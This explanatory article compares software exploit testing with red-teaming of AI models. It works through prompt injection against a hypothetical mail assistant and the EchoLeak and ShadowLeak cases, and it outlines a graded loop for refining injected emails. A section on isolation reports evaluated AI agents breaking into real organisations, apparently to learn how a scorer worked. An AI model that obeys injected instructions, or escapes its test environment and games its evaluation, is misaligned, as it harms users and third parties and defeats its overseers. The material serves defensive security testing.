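# Security testing of AI systems: adversarial tests of model behaviour compared with exploit testing of software

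## What each kind of test examines

Security testing is the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before an intruder uses them. Attackers can target either the code of an AI system or its learned model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, and there is a kind of test for each. Exploit testing looks for an input or a sequence of actions that makes the system's code violate a security rule, and it proves the weakness by carrying out the violation. Behavioural testing, which many people call AI red teaming, looks for inputs that make the model produce outputs or take actions that its makers have forbidden. Both usually apply to the same product. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, describe most AI systems as one or more models inside many layers of traditional software, and say that attackers target whichever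 part is weakest.

### Two attacks on a mail assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff a mail assistant, which they use through a web front end. The assistant runs on a language model that the company has fine-tuned, meaning that it trained an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, in this case its past support tickets. For each question, the assistant searches a document store and adds what it finds to the model's input. The model can also send mail through a tool. Similar products are on the market. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* reports that Anthropic's assistant Claude can, if the user allows it, send, answer and forward Gmail messages without asking for approval.

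An outsider could break into the web server without using the model, by sending a malformed request. The code that parses the request mishandles it, and the server runs the attacker's instructions. The attacker may then be able to read the document store, send mail in the company's name, or copy the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

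On 29 November 2025, Lachlan Davidson reported a flaw of this kind in React Server Components, part of a toolkit for building web applications. React (2025) published it on 3 December with a severity of 10.0, the maximum on the standard CVSS scale. The cause was unsafe deserialisation, in which the server rebuilt function calls from the content of web requests, so a crafted request could make it run arbitrary code without a login (CERT-EU, *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components*, 2025). The vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) lists the flaw as actively exploited. Site owners fixed it by installing a corrected version.

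The mail attack needs no malformed input. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant to find certain private messages and forward them to a given address. When the employee later asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model receives the email's text along with the request and produces a call to the mail tool, which sends the messages. All the code works as written. The server handles a valid request, the store returns documents the employee is allowed to read, and the tool sends a well-formed email.

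In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security showed Microsoft that a single email could make its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, leak internal data without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the service in May, before the attack was made public in June, and reported no sign that anyone had used it (Reddy and Gujral, *EchoLeak*, 2025). ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, sent the stolen data out from the provider's own servers, so the victim's company might find no trace on its machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that in both cases every component can appear legitimate in isolation.

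However, Aim's EchoLeak attack also depended on a gap in each of the defences Microsoft had put around the model: an input classifier, an output filter and a browser policy. A link filter that misses one way of writing a link has an ordinary software defect. But exploit tests of those defences would not have explained why the model acted on a stranger's email.

Criminals have begun to try the technique. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that the security company Barracuda analysed a campaign whose emails contained both a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. Barracuda did not say how large the campaign was.

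### How a program's path depends on its input

A program is a list of instructions, some of which are branches that test a condition to determine which instruction comes next. When a request arrives at the assistant's front end, the code might first compare its length with a limit. If the request is too long, an error routine runs. Otherwise, the code checks the field that states the type of content, and sends plain text, attachments and packaged function calls to different routines. A later branch checks for a valid login. The sequence of instructions that the program follows for a given input is called its execution path. Twenty independent yes-or-no branches in a row allow more than a million paths, and real programs have many thousands of branches.

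A security rule forbids certain outcomes, such as someone without a login running code on the server. A vulnerability is a path through the program that breaks such a rule and that an attacker's input can reach. A dangerous instruction behind a check that no outside input can pass is harmless for now, but it may become a vulnerability if someone removes the check. Developers may also not realise that an attacker can reach a vulnerable path. The React team warned that an application might be vulnerable if it supported Server Components, even if its developers had written no server functions of their own. To prove that a vulnerability exists, a tester supplies an input that makes the program follow the forbidden path.

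An input that makes a program misbehave can be hard to find. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves for exactly one input value. If the value is 32 bits long, a random guess hits it about once in 4.3 billion tries. One common response is fuzzing, in which testers run a program on very many generated inputs and watch for crashes or other faults. Another is to measure coverage, the share of the code's branches or statements that the tests have exercised. High coverage raises confidence because the tests have triggered more execution paths (*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, 2021), though even full coverage does not guarantee correct behaviour. Coverage is useful mainly because it shows testers which parts of the code no test has run, so they can read those parts themselves.

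### How a language model computes its output

A description of a language model looks very different. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives a complete GPT-type model, including its training and use, in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode. Nearly all current language models are based on the transformer design.

1. A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.
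2. For each token the program looks up a list of numbers, a vector, in a table of weights and combines it with information about the token's position.
3. In the attention step the program multiplies these vectors by further tables of weights. The current token gets a query vector q, and each token t in its context gets a key vector kₜ and a value vector vₜ. The program then computes αₜ = exp(q·kₜ/√d) / Σᵤ exp(q·kᵤ/√d), where d is the length of the query vector, and adds up the products αₜvₜ. Since the α's are positive and sum to one, the result is a weighted average in which tokens with a better-matching key count for more.
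4. More multiplications follow, and the program repeats the procedure through all the model's layers, each with its own weights.
5. A last multiplication and normalisation yield a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Sampling code picks one, appends it to the text, and the computation starts again for the next token.

The attention procedure, as Phuong and Hutter write it, has a single branch, an "if" that depends on the tokens' positions and not on their meaning. When the model predicts text from left to right, this condition lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. A prompt that asks for a summary of a meeting and a prompt of equal length that asks for the director's private mail therefore run through the same look-ups, multiplications and sums in the same order, with different numbers. If the model refuses the request for private mail, the refusal comes from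 the weights, as the summary does, and not from a line of code.

The mail attack works for the same reason. David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares it with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up as a command to a database. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by passing the typed text to the database through a separate channel, so that the database engine can never treat it as a command. A language model has no such channel. It receives the operator's instructions and the stranger's mail as tokens in one sequence, and only computes a likely next token.

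One prompt can therefore exercise nearly all of the inference code, the code that runs the finished model, and reveal almost nothing about how the model behaves on other prompts. Pei and colleagues observed this early on in image classifiers, driving models and malware detectors. For most of the systems they tested, a single randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the network's neurons, the small computing units that make it up. A coverage report on the mail assistant's inference library would show that the library runs, but not whether the assistant forwards private mail to strangers.

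Pei and colleagues proposed counting the neurons that tests activate instead of the branches they run. A neuron whose output is zero has no influence on the neurons after it, so the pattern of active neurons might serve as the equivalent of a path through a program. The idea was reasonable, but neuron counts have turned out to be a weak substitute. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) cites a finding that testers can easily assemble a set of inputs that activates every neuron, while the network remains vulnerable to trivial adversarial examples, which are inputs with small deliberate changes that cause an error. A program's branches at least reflect how the programmer divided the cases, but neurons aren't guaranteed to match any such division, so a high neuron count gives little indication of which behaviours remain untested.

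### Where the claim needs qualifying

Some models use different parts of their weights depending on the content. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several blocks of weights called experts, and a router picks a few of them for every token. Mixtral 8x7B has 32 layers of eight experts and uses two per layer for each token. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, recorded the router's choices for ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. Most experts were used for both groups. On average, it took about 210 of the 256 combinations of layer and expert to account for 95% of a prompt's routing, with little difference between harmless (209.6) and harmful (212.9) prompts.

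The routing still has some bearing on safety. When Siddiky switched off the five experts most associated with harmless prompts, the model refused or failed to usefully answer 14 of 100 harmful prompts, down from 24. The drop of ten should be treated with caution, because the study is small and a companion experiment with a different set of experts started from 34 such responses instead of 24. The experts in a layer all apply the same formula, so the router changes which weights enter the calculation far more than which code runs.

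Input length also affects execution. A longer prompt repeats the same steps more times, and a model that has learned a fixed set of positions cannot accept text beyond its maximum, so the surrounding code must shorten or reject it. That check is a true branch, where ordinary bugs occur. The sampling code also has branches. It applies the operator's settings and stops when the model produces an end marker, so a short refusal takes fewer rounds than a long answer.

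The filters and tools around the model matter most here. If the mail assistant screens incoming mail with a classifier, its code compares the classifier's score with a threshold and either drops the mail or lets it through. The code also checks whether the model's output contains a call to the mail tool. A harmful and a harmless mail can therefore take different paths through the assistant, even though they take practically the same path through the model. Exploit testers can verify that the code works correctly for scores on both sides of the threshold. But the classifier's weights determine which side a given mail falls on, and harmful and harmless mail take practically the same path through the classifier too.

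### Names for the tests and the attacks

The best-known form of exploit testing is the penetration test, an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a system that ends with a report of the weaknesses used. Behavioural testers speak mostly of jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input from the user that makes a model break the rules its developers trained it to follow. In prompt injection, instructions placed in the text a model reads make it act against its operator or its user. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in a document, an email or a web page. An employee who gets the mail assistant to write something forbidden is the attacker in a jailbreak, but in the mail attack the employee is the victim. David C suggests that security staff think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider who lacks them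 can exploit.

"Red team" is older than any of these terms. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency brought the practice into computer security, where "red team" came to mean people who try to break into a network or a building as a real adversary would.

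For language models, the meaning of "red teaming" then narrowed to testing by prompts. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, the White House co-hosted a "red team" competition at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023. Thousands of people signed up to test eight language models by prompting them. Their tasks included making a model confidently give a wrong answer to a mathematical problem and making it reveal a fictitious credit card number. Prompting suits such an event because it requires no access to the inside of a model. But CSET objects that the narrow usage leaves out model theft, data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns) and every AI system that is not a language model. It also shifts attention from security, meaning defence against malicious actors, to safety, meaning the reduction of harm from misuse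 or malfunction.

The term "red-teaming" still has no settled meaning. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed cases from industry and the research literature and found that the activities given this name differed in their purpose, what they tested, their setting and the decisions they informed. Some teams test the whole system. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team once used prompt injection to make an application write a script, and then ran the script to extract private user data. So a company that says it has "red-teamed" its mail assistant may mean an afternoon of hostile prompts or a months-long attack on everything from the web server to the training data.

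Sinha and colleagues argue that the two kinds of test should belong to a single discipline because attackers ignore the boundary between them. They cite a literature review in which no paper on cyber red teams mentioned an attack on an AI component. They also set out the opposing case, which is that software and AI systems differ in kind and that rules borrowed from cybersecurity would hamper a young field. Sinha and colleagues seem to be right about the scope of a test, as the mail assistant is open to both attacks at once. Their opponents have a point about method, because testing a program means looking for a path, and a model has hardly any paths to find. The table compares the two kinds of test.

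| | Exploit testing | Behavioural testing |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The code, and the paths that an input can reach in it | The trained model, and the outputs that its weights produce |
| Input | Requests, files or sequences of actions, often malformed | Text or other content, often well-formed, from a user or an outside source |
| Proof of failure | The code breaks a security rule during the test | The model produces a forbidden output or action, often only in some of many trials |
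| Remedy | Usually a small change to the code | Further training, filters and limits on tools, which reduce the risk but seldom remove it |

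## Planning the test: scope, testers and rules

Before a security test of the mail assistant, the planners name the harms that matter, write a threat model, list the entry points, settle the testers' access and agree the rules of engagement. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation for software security, recommends a similar order in its AI Exchange guide, *AI security testing*. The guide starts with objectives and scope, then moves to a study of the system, its threats and possible attack scenarios, and then to the tests. Exploit testers and behavioural testers can follow the same steps, but they write down different things at each one.

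### Harms

Exploit testers usually describe a harm as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. For the mail assistant, they would list what an intruder could steal, alter or shut down, such as the mailboxes, the document store, the keys on the server and the model's weights. Behavioural testers list harmful outputs and actions, such as forwarding private mail to a stranger, promising a customer a refund the company does not owe, or repeating personal details from old support tickets.

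The loss of private mail belongs on both lists, because a broken server or a model that follows harmful instructions can cause it. Planners can easily overlook this if they list techniques, such as "prompt injection", instead of outcomes. If the plan lists "private mail leaves the company", both teams will look for ways to make it happen. Majumdar and colleagues also want the people responsible for a system to state what it must never do, because this often reveals unstated assumptions.

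Sinha and colleagues advise planners to rank a long list by valuing each asset and estimating how likely attackers are to exploit it. For harms outside computer security, they recommend bringing in specialists, such as psychologists for effects on mental health. They also repeat the criticism that jailbreak research often ignores easier ways to get the same content, such as a web search. For example, it is far more serious if an employee tricks the mail assistant into quoting the director's mail than into writing an insult, which he could have typed himself.

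### The threat model

A threat model states who the attackers are, what access and resources they have, and what they want. CSET gives an example very close to the mail assistant, in which a company's AI assistant can read, write and send email and has access to private data. The attackers know something about the system and want the data. The vulnerability is that the assistant follows hidden instructions, and the possible impact is that the company's finances or plans become public. CSET treats the threat model as the core of the exercise because it determines which tests are in scope and which outputs count as harmful.

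Microsoft's AI red team developed a five-part scheme from its tests of more than 100 products. The scheme can describe both kinds of attack in the same terms, and the table applies it to the two attacks on the mail assistant.

| Part of the scheme | Attack on the web server | Attack by email |
|---|---|---|
| System: the model or application under test | The assistant, from front end to mail tool | The same |
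| Actor: the person whom the testers imitate | An outsider who can reach the front end | An outsider who knows an employee's address |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures: the stages of the attack, the methods and the exact steps | Probe the front end, then send a malformed request | Learn how the assistant handles mail, then send it instructions |
| Weakness: what makes the attack possible | The server rebuilds function calls from untrusted requests | The model has no separate channel for instructions |
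| Impact: what follows from it | Private mail leaves the company, and the attacker may control the server | Private mail leaves the company |

Where possible, Microsoft's team maps the tactics and techniques to two public catalogues from the non-profit MITRE, ATT&CK for attacks on computer systems and ATLAS for attacks on machine learning systems. The scheme also covers actors who mean no harm. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a contract to Anna, and it picks the wrong Anna. The impact resembles that of the email attack, but a penetration tester would probably leave the case out because nobody attacked anything.

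Attackers may also work inside the company, and Majumdar and colleagues say that most AI experts fail to consider them. A reasonable threat model for the mail assistant would include at least four actors besides the careless employee: a stranger who can only send mail, a customer whose support ticket may end up in the fine-tuning data, an employee who wants to read other people's mail, and an administrator who can replace the weights. Exploit testers working alone might overlook the customer because filing a ticket breaks no rule in the code, while behavioural testers might overlook the administrator because replacing the weights doesn't require a prompt.

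### Entry points

To map the attack surface, exploit testers list hosts, endpoints (the addresses at which a server accepts requests), accounts and dependencies (the outside software the system relies on). Behavioural testers list every channel through which text reaches the model, the tools the model can call, and its capabilities. The next table gives both lists for the mail assistant.

| Part | Exploit testers list | Behavioural testers list | Exploit testers alone would miss | Behavioural testers alone would miss |
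|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web front end | Hosts, endpoints, logins, third-party packages | The chat box and the text of uploaded files | A polite request that gets round the model's training | A malformed request that takes over the server |
| Incoming mail | The mail server and the code that opens attachments | Subject lines, message bodies, quoted replies, attachments | A well-formed email that contains instructions | An attachment that crashes the code |
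| Document store | Database accounts and access rights | Every document that a search can return, and its author | An approved document that contains instructions | A database account with too many rights |
| Mail tool | Its keys and the checks on each call | Possible recipients, and whether a person must confirm | A valid call that no employee wanted | Keys that an intruder can read |
| Model | The inference library, the weight files and the rights to change them | The languages, images and file formats that the model can read | A new ability that opens a new channel | Stolen or replaced weights |
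| Support tickets | Accounts that can read or edit them | Customers' text that enters fine-tuning | A harmful ticket filed through the normal form | An outsider with direct access to the files |

The assistant that searches the document store can pass one team's test and still be unsafe. It might search with the rights of the employee who asks, or with a service account that can read everything. If it uses the service account, the model's refusals to quote the director's files may be their only protection. Behavioural testers who make fifty requests and get fifty refusals could report that the files are safe. Exploit testers would find the problem in minutes by checking the account's rights, but they might consider a correctly restricted account sufficient, even though a hostile document could still reach the model through it.

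The list needs to include the model's capabilities because they change what an outsider can send. If a model can read text in images, any picture in an email can carry instructions to it, including pictures that a text filter cannot check. A newer model from the supplier may add this capability without any change to the company's own code, and the addition would not appear in a list of hosts and endpoints.

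CSET (2025), which draws on a workshop with people from universities, government and industry, found that most AI red-team exercises examine single models in isolation. This is understandable because testers have limited time, but it misses failures that arise when the model exchanges data with other services. Sinha and colleagues add that safe components can form an unsafe system, and that the right controls can make a system secure even if its components are insecure. The two teams therefore need a shared map of how data moves between the parts, especially for chained attacks, in which a model's output triggers a fault in the code.

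### Testers and their access

An exploit team needs people who know web servers, networks and the programming languages in use, while a behavioural team needs people who know the subject and the users. Majumdar and colleagues cite findings that most testing processes cover only English, and that employees who take part often have little training in language, culture or law. If the company's customers write in Polish and Turkish, the behavioural team should include people who can write a convincing email in both. Some behavioural tests produce disturbing material, and Sinha and colleagues advise planners to limit testers' exposure to it and offer them support afterwards.

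Exploit testers may start with only a web address, or with accounts, network diagrams and source code. Behavioural testers may have only the chat window, or they may be able to see the operator's hidden instructions, switch off filters and examine the weights. Testers with little access show what an outsider could do, but they may spend most of their time learning things that a patient attacker would eventually find out. Testers with more access find weaknesses sooner, though an outsider may be unable to exploit some of them. One sensible compromise is to give testers extensive access and record the least access an attacker would need for each finding.

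CSET suggests that tests of a model's safeguards could always include a version of the model without the safeguards. Suppose the mail assistant ignores a hostile email while its input classifier is on. If it obeys the same email with the classifier off, the classifier stopped the attack. If it ignores the email both times, the test gives no evidence about the classifier.

Testers should choose tools after the threat model is ready, because most tools are built around a particular threat model. CSET examined 23 resources for AI red teaming, of which 18 could run tests directly and five only helped testers prepare them. Garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, runs a fixed set of prompts and centres on prompt injection. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, suits many threat models, but testers must supply the data and write much of the code. A team that ran only an injection tool on the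 mail assistant would miss errors such as the contract sent to the wrong Anna.

### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement are a written agreement on what testers may test, how and when they may do it, and whom they report to. According to Sinha and colleagues, the rules should also cover legal protection for the testers, limits that prevent accidental damage, and deadlines for fixing and publishing weaknesses. The company sets the scope and says what it wants to receive, such as a report or a demonstration. The testers stay within the agreed limits and report their findings through the agreed channel.

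For an exploit test, such an agreement typically specifies the permitted addresses and hours, whether testers may overload a server, and how far to go once inside. For a behavioural test of the mail assistant, the planners also have to decide whether testers use real or invented mailboxes, who may read transcripts that could contain private mail, and how many requests testers may send, given that each one costs money.

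If the company rents its model from a provider, the company's permission may not be enough, because the provider's usage policy applies to the testers too. Sinha and colleagues point out that the policies of leading AI providers often don't protect good-faith security research. The provider could still block the account halfway through a test that involves hundreds of hostile prompts, so the plan should include the provider's written consent.

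The rules must also name someone who can stop the test. The preparation steps in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) cover the test environment and the escalation flow, meaning who informs whom when something goes wrong.

### Why isolation belongs in the rules

Gaps in test environments led to two incidents in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

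AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR believes the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

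The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI was therefore unaware for nine days that its test had gone out of bounds.

In a conventional penetration test, people choose each action or set up the tools that do, and they can check an address against the agreed list. In these evaluations, the models chose the actions. A signed document does not restrain a model, and an instruction in its prompt works only if the model obeys, which is often what the test is meant to find out. The network therefore has to enforce the limits. The rules should require that the test system can reach only named addresses and holds no working passwords for anything outside, and that someone watches its outgoing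 traffic and can cut it off. Exploit testers are the right people to try to break this isolation before the behavioural test starts.

Both incidents involved evaluations of hacking ability, so they are little evidence of how often a mail assistant would attack anyone. But the assistant needs no hacking skill to do damage during a test, because the company has given it a tool that sends mail. If testers plant a hostile email and leave the real tool connected, the assistant may leak real messages to a real address. It is safer to replace the tool with a copy that records each message without sending it, and to fill the mailboxes with invented mail.

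### The phases of a test, in a manual and in the literature

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October 2026, puts these steps into a longer sequence of eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company, described the phases in the draft for public comment. The company contributed to the manual, and its jailbreak technique appears in the manual's appendix.

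1. In planning, the team defines objectives, brings together the necessary skills and sets the rules of engagement.
2. In reconnaissance, testers gather information about the target. They may, for example, infer which family a model belongs to from the way it refuses unsafe requests.
3. In mapping, they chart entry points, data flows and safeguards, and compare the chart with catalogues of known threats to produce a list of tests.
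4. Exploitation covers the attacks themselves, from prompt injection to the poisoning of training data.
5. In the persistence phase, testers examine whether an attack can outlast a single chat session, for instance by corrupting an agent's memory.
6. Impact assessment measures what data the attack exposed and how far the damage could spread.
7. Reporting turns the results into scores that others can reproduce.
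8. In remediation, the team turns successful attacks into regression tests, which it repeats after every change, and into rules for monitoring.

The rules of engagement come before reconnaissance because probing a live system is already testing and requires permission. Planners can list some entry points from documents and interviews, but testers will usually find more. The rules should cover whether testers may attack a new entry point immediately or must ask first.

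Most of these phases are familiar from penetration testing, but research on AI red teaming has paid little attention to the early ones. Sinha and colleagues present figures from an earlier review by the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which sorted 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams by the stages they covered. None of the AI papers reported pre-engagement work, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software, but all reported an attack on an AI component. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on AI, but they covered the other stages better.

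These zeros are unlikely to be due to chance. If the 99 papers were a random sample, any stage that appeared in more than about 3% of all such papers would have had at least a 95% chance of appearing in the sample. It is less certain that the zeros reflect what working teams do. An academic paper on a new jailbreak has no client, so there is no agreement to report. Commercial teams do have clients, but their reports are usually confidential, and CSET notes that companies seldom publish details of their testing. Microsoft's scheme, which explicitly includes the system and the actor, suggests that at least one large team does the planning that is missing from the literature.

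The way the papers were sorted may also have produced some of the contrast. A paper is unlikely to count as work on AI red teaming unless it attacks an AI component, so the 100% figure is nearly true by definition. The review also shares several authors with the 2025 paper, which argues for merging the two fields. The count still shows that someone who learns AI red teaming from research papers will read a great deal about attacks and almost nothing about scoping.

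### One discipline or two

The gap between the two literatures has led to a dispute about where AI testing belongs. Writing for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2024, Spring and Bawa argue in *AI Red Teaming* that AI red teaming is part of AI testing, which is itself part of the testing, evaluation, verification and validation that engineers have applied to software for more than four decades. They base this on three claims about software in general.

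Software has always had safety risks. Spring and Bawa cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults led to several deaths in the 1980s. The cause was a race condition, an error that occurs when operations run in the wrong order. Security testers therefore had to think about physical harm before AI. The case is less useful as a guide to method, because engineers could trace the Therac-25's failures to code and correct the order of operations. If the mail assistant writes something cruel to a distressed customer, engineers have no equivalent line of code to correct, and people may disagree about whether the reply was a failure.

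Spring and Bawa also claim that all software needs tests of validity and reliability. They give the example of automated braking, which has to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. Its designers model the car's dynamics, estimate how likely certain events are, add a safety margin and test whether the real system matches the design. The example supports their claim only in part. Speed, distance and grip are quantities, so engineers can measure how far an untested condition is from a tested one. Nobody has a measure of similarity between emails that guarantees the assistant will behave similarly on similar messages. Cars also often use a learned model to recognise pedestrians, in which case the braking system, meant as an example of ordinary software, already contains AI.

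The third claim, that software is "fundamentally probabilistic", is the weakest because it combines several different things. Spring and Bawa invoke Rice's theorem, which shows that no single procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property, when the property concerns what programs compute and only some programs have it. This limits general proof but doesn't involve chance, and engineers can still prove things about particular programs. Spring and Bawa also mention a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX, where changing one or a few bytes of input could give an attacker total control. That shows sensitivity to input, which is also different from randomness.

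Race conditions are a better example, since the same input may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Exploit testers who look for them have to repeat their attempts, as behavioural testers do. But a programmer can remove a race condition by forcing the operations into a fixed order. An operator can also remove the deliberate randomness from a language model's choice of words, but this does not make the model safe. The model may then give the same answer to the same email every time, but a different answer if one word of the email changes.

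The three claims support a common framework for planning and documentation, which is most of what Spring and Bawa ask for. Both accept that the tools and technical details differ, and the claims do not show that a good software tester already knows how to test a model.

Sinha and colleagues, who also favour a single discipline, classify AI red teaming as a domain-specific evolution of cyber red teaming. They point out that cybersecurity absorbed the internet, cloud services and connected devices without splitting into separate fields. The choice of classification affects the plan. Software testers check whether a product is fit for its purpose, so the contract sent to the wrong Anna is clearly their concern. A cyber red team imitates an adversary, and that case has none, but such a team is more likely to attack the web server when the model proves difficult. CSET reports that some experts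 consider attacking a model with prompts closer to boundary or stress testing of software than to traditional cyber red teaming. That view supports CISA's classification for tests of the model alone, but Sinha and colleagues have the better argument for a test of the whole assistant.

Others would keep the two fields separate. Bajema (2024) argues in *How Red Teaming Goes Wrong in AI* that the most advanced models need a range of strategies, not just a tool recycled from cybersecurity. Some critics of a merger want separate centres for disclosing AI vulnerabilities and separate bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report weaknesses) with their own rules. One case gives some support for such centres. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the vulnerability, but Google later released models with the same one. Sinha and colleagues, who report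 the case, blame poor coordination. A shared reporting channel might have helped, but it would not have to be only for AI.

Majumdar and colleagues partly agree with each side. They accept CISA's view that red teaming belongs within software testing, but also propose disclosure centres for AI, where a company could subscribe to reports about a particular model. They warn that cybersecurity practices may not transfer fully to systems that behave probabilistically and depend so much on their social setting. No one in this dispute offers a comparison of what a merged team and two separate teams find when they test the same system, which would be the most useful evidence.

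More broadly, Majumdar and colleagues propose reviewing a system's whole life cycle in seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. A test of the finished mail assistant covers only part of this. At inception, reviewers would ask whether the task needs AI at all, and might ask why an assistant that mostly summarises mail should be able to send it. If the company decides it should not, the email attack loses its easiest way to get data out before anyone has written a test. At retirement, reviewers would check what happens to the old tickets, logs and backups, which can expose private data long after the company has switched the assistant off.

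## Searching for inputs that cause a failure

Neither kind of tester can try every input, so both use the system's response to one input to choose the next. Exploit testers can see which branches of the code an input reaches. Behavioural testers usually see only the model's reply and its tool calls, and have to judge from those whether they are getting closer to a failure.

### Fuzzing guided by coverage

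The mail assistant's code for opening attachments from strangers is an obvious target for fuzzing. Random bytes rarely get far, because the code rejects any file that does not look like a known format. Many fuzzers therefore start from valid files and use coverage as feedback. To measure coverage, testers instrument the program before the run by adding small pieces of code that record each branch an input reaches.

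1. Take a seed, a stored input, from a queue. At the start the queue holds a few ordinary attachments.
2. Mutate the seed by flipping bits, deleting or repeating blocks, or joining parts of two files.
3. Run the instrumented program on the result and record the branches.
4. If the program crashes or hangs, save the input.
5. If the input reached a branch that no earlier input had reached, add it to the queue. Otherwise discard it.
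6. Return to the first step until the time runs out.
7. Sort the crashes. Testers group those with the same cause, shorten each input as far as possible, and work out which ones an attacker could exploit.

Some serious errors don't crash the program immediately. For example, code that reads a few bytes past the end of a buffer may keep running with whatever data it read. Testers therefore often build the program with a sanitiser, which adds checks that stop the program as soon as such an error occurs.

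### A four-byte password

Suppose the attachment code has a bug that only files starting with a certain four-byte password can reach. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible passwords. At a thousand per second, trying them all would take about 50 days.

If the program instead compares the bytes one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, a file with the correct first byte reaches the second comparison. That is a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps the file and continues from there. If it knows which byte to change, it needs at most 256 tries for each byte, or 4 × 256 = 1,024 in total, which takes about a second. A fuzzer that picks both the byte and its new value at random needs about 4,096 tries on average, still a tiny fraction of 4.3 billion.

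The saving depends on how the programmer wrote the check. If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, a file with three correct bytes reaches no more code than a file with none, so the fuzzer has to guess all four at once. Some fuzzers split such comparisons into smaller ones so that partial matches reach new code.

Symbolic execution can find the password without guessing. The tool treats the input bytes as unknowns, collects the conditions that lead to the guarded code, and has a solver compute bytes that satisfy them. Large programs have too many paths for the tool to explore them all, and a solver will usually fail if the program checks a cryptographic hash of the password. Testers often save the method for branches the fuzzer can't get past.

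Manual code review is slow, but a reviewer might see a password in the source. Reviewers can also recognise faults that never cause a crash, such as a document search that uses a service account with too many rights.

### The behavioural search loop

Behavioural testers follow a similar loop, with a score in place of the branch record.

1. Choose a goal from the threat model, such as making the assistant send a private message to an outside address.
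2. Propose an input, in this case an email that gives the assistant some reason to do so.
3. Run the assistant, and read its reply and its tool calls.
4. Score how close the result came to the goal.
5. Revise the email in light of the reply and the score, or return to an earlier version, and try again until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

If a score records only success or failure, testers can't tell which failed attempts came close, just as a fuzzer can't tell when a guess is partly right against the one-step password check. A graded score is more helpful. Testers could give an email no points if the assistant ignores its instructions, one if the assistant repeats them in its summary, two if it searches for the private messages, three if it drafts the outgoing mail and four if it sends it. An email that earns two points is worth varying to see whether a new version earns more.

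Even a graded score is a weaker guide than the branches in the password example. A correct byte stays correct while the fuzzer works on the next one, but a change of wording that makes the model more likely to search the mailbox may make it less likely to send anything. The person or model assigning the points can also be wrong.

Code coverage can't replace the score, because the model runs nearly the same code for every email. The code around the model branches when the model calls a tool, but testers can already see those calls in the tool's log.

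### Who or what proposes the inputs

Human testers need no more access than an ordinary user or a stranger with an email address. They can use what they know about the company, for instance that the finance department expects urgent requests at the end of the quarter. However, *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual red teaming as slow, expensive and hard to repeat often, and adds that people may work inconsistently and overlook some kinds of attack.

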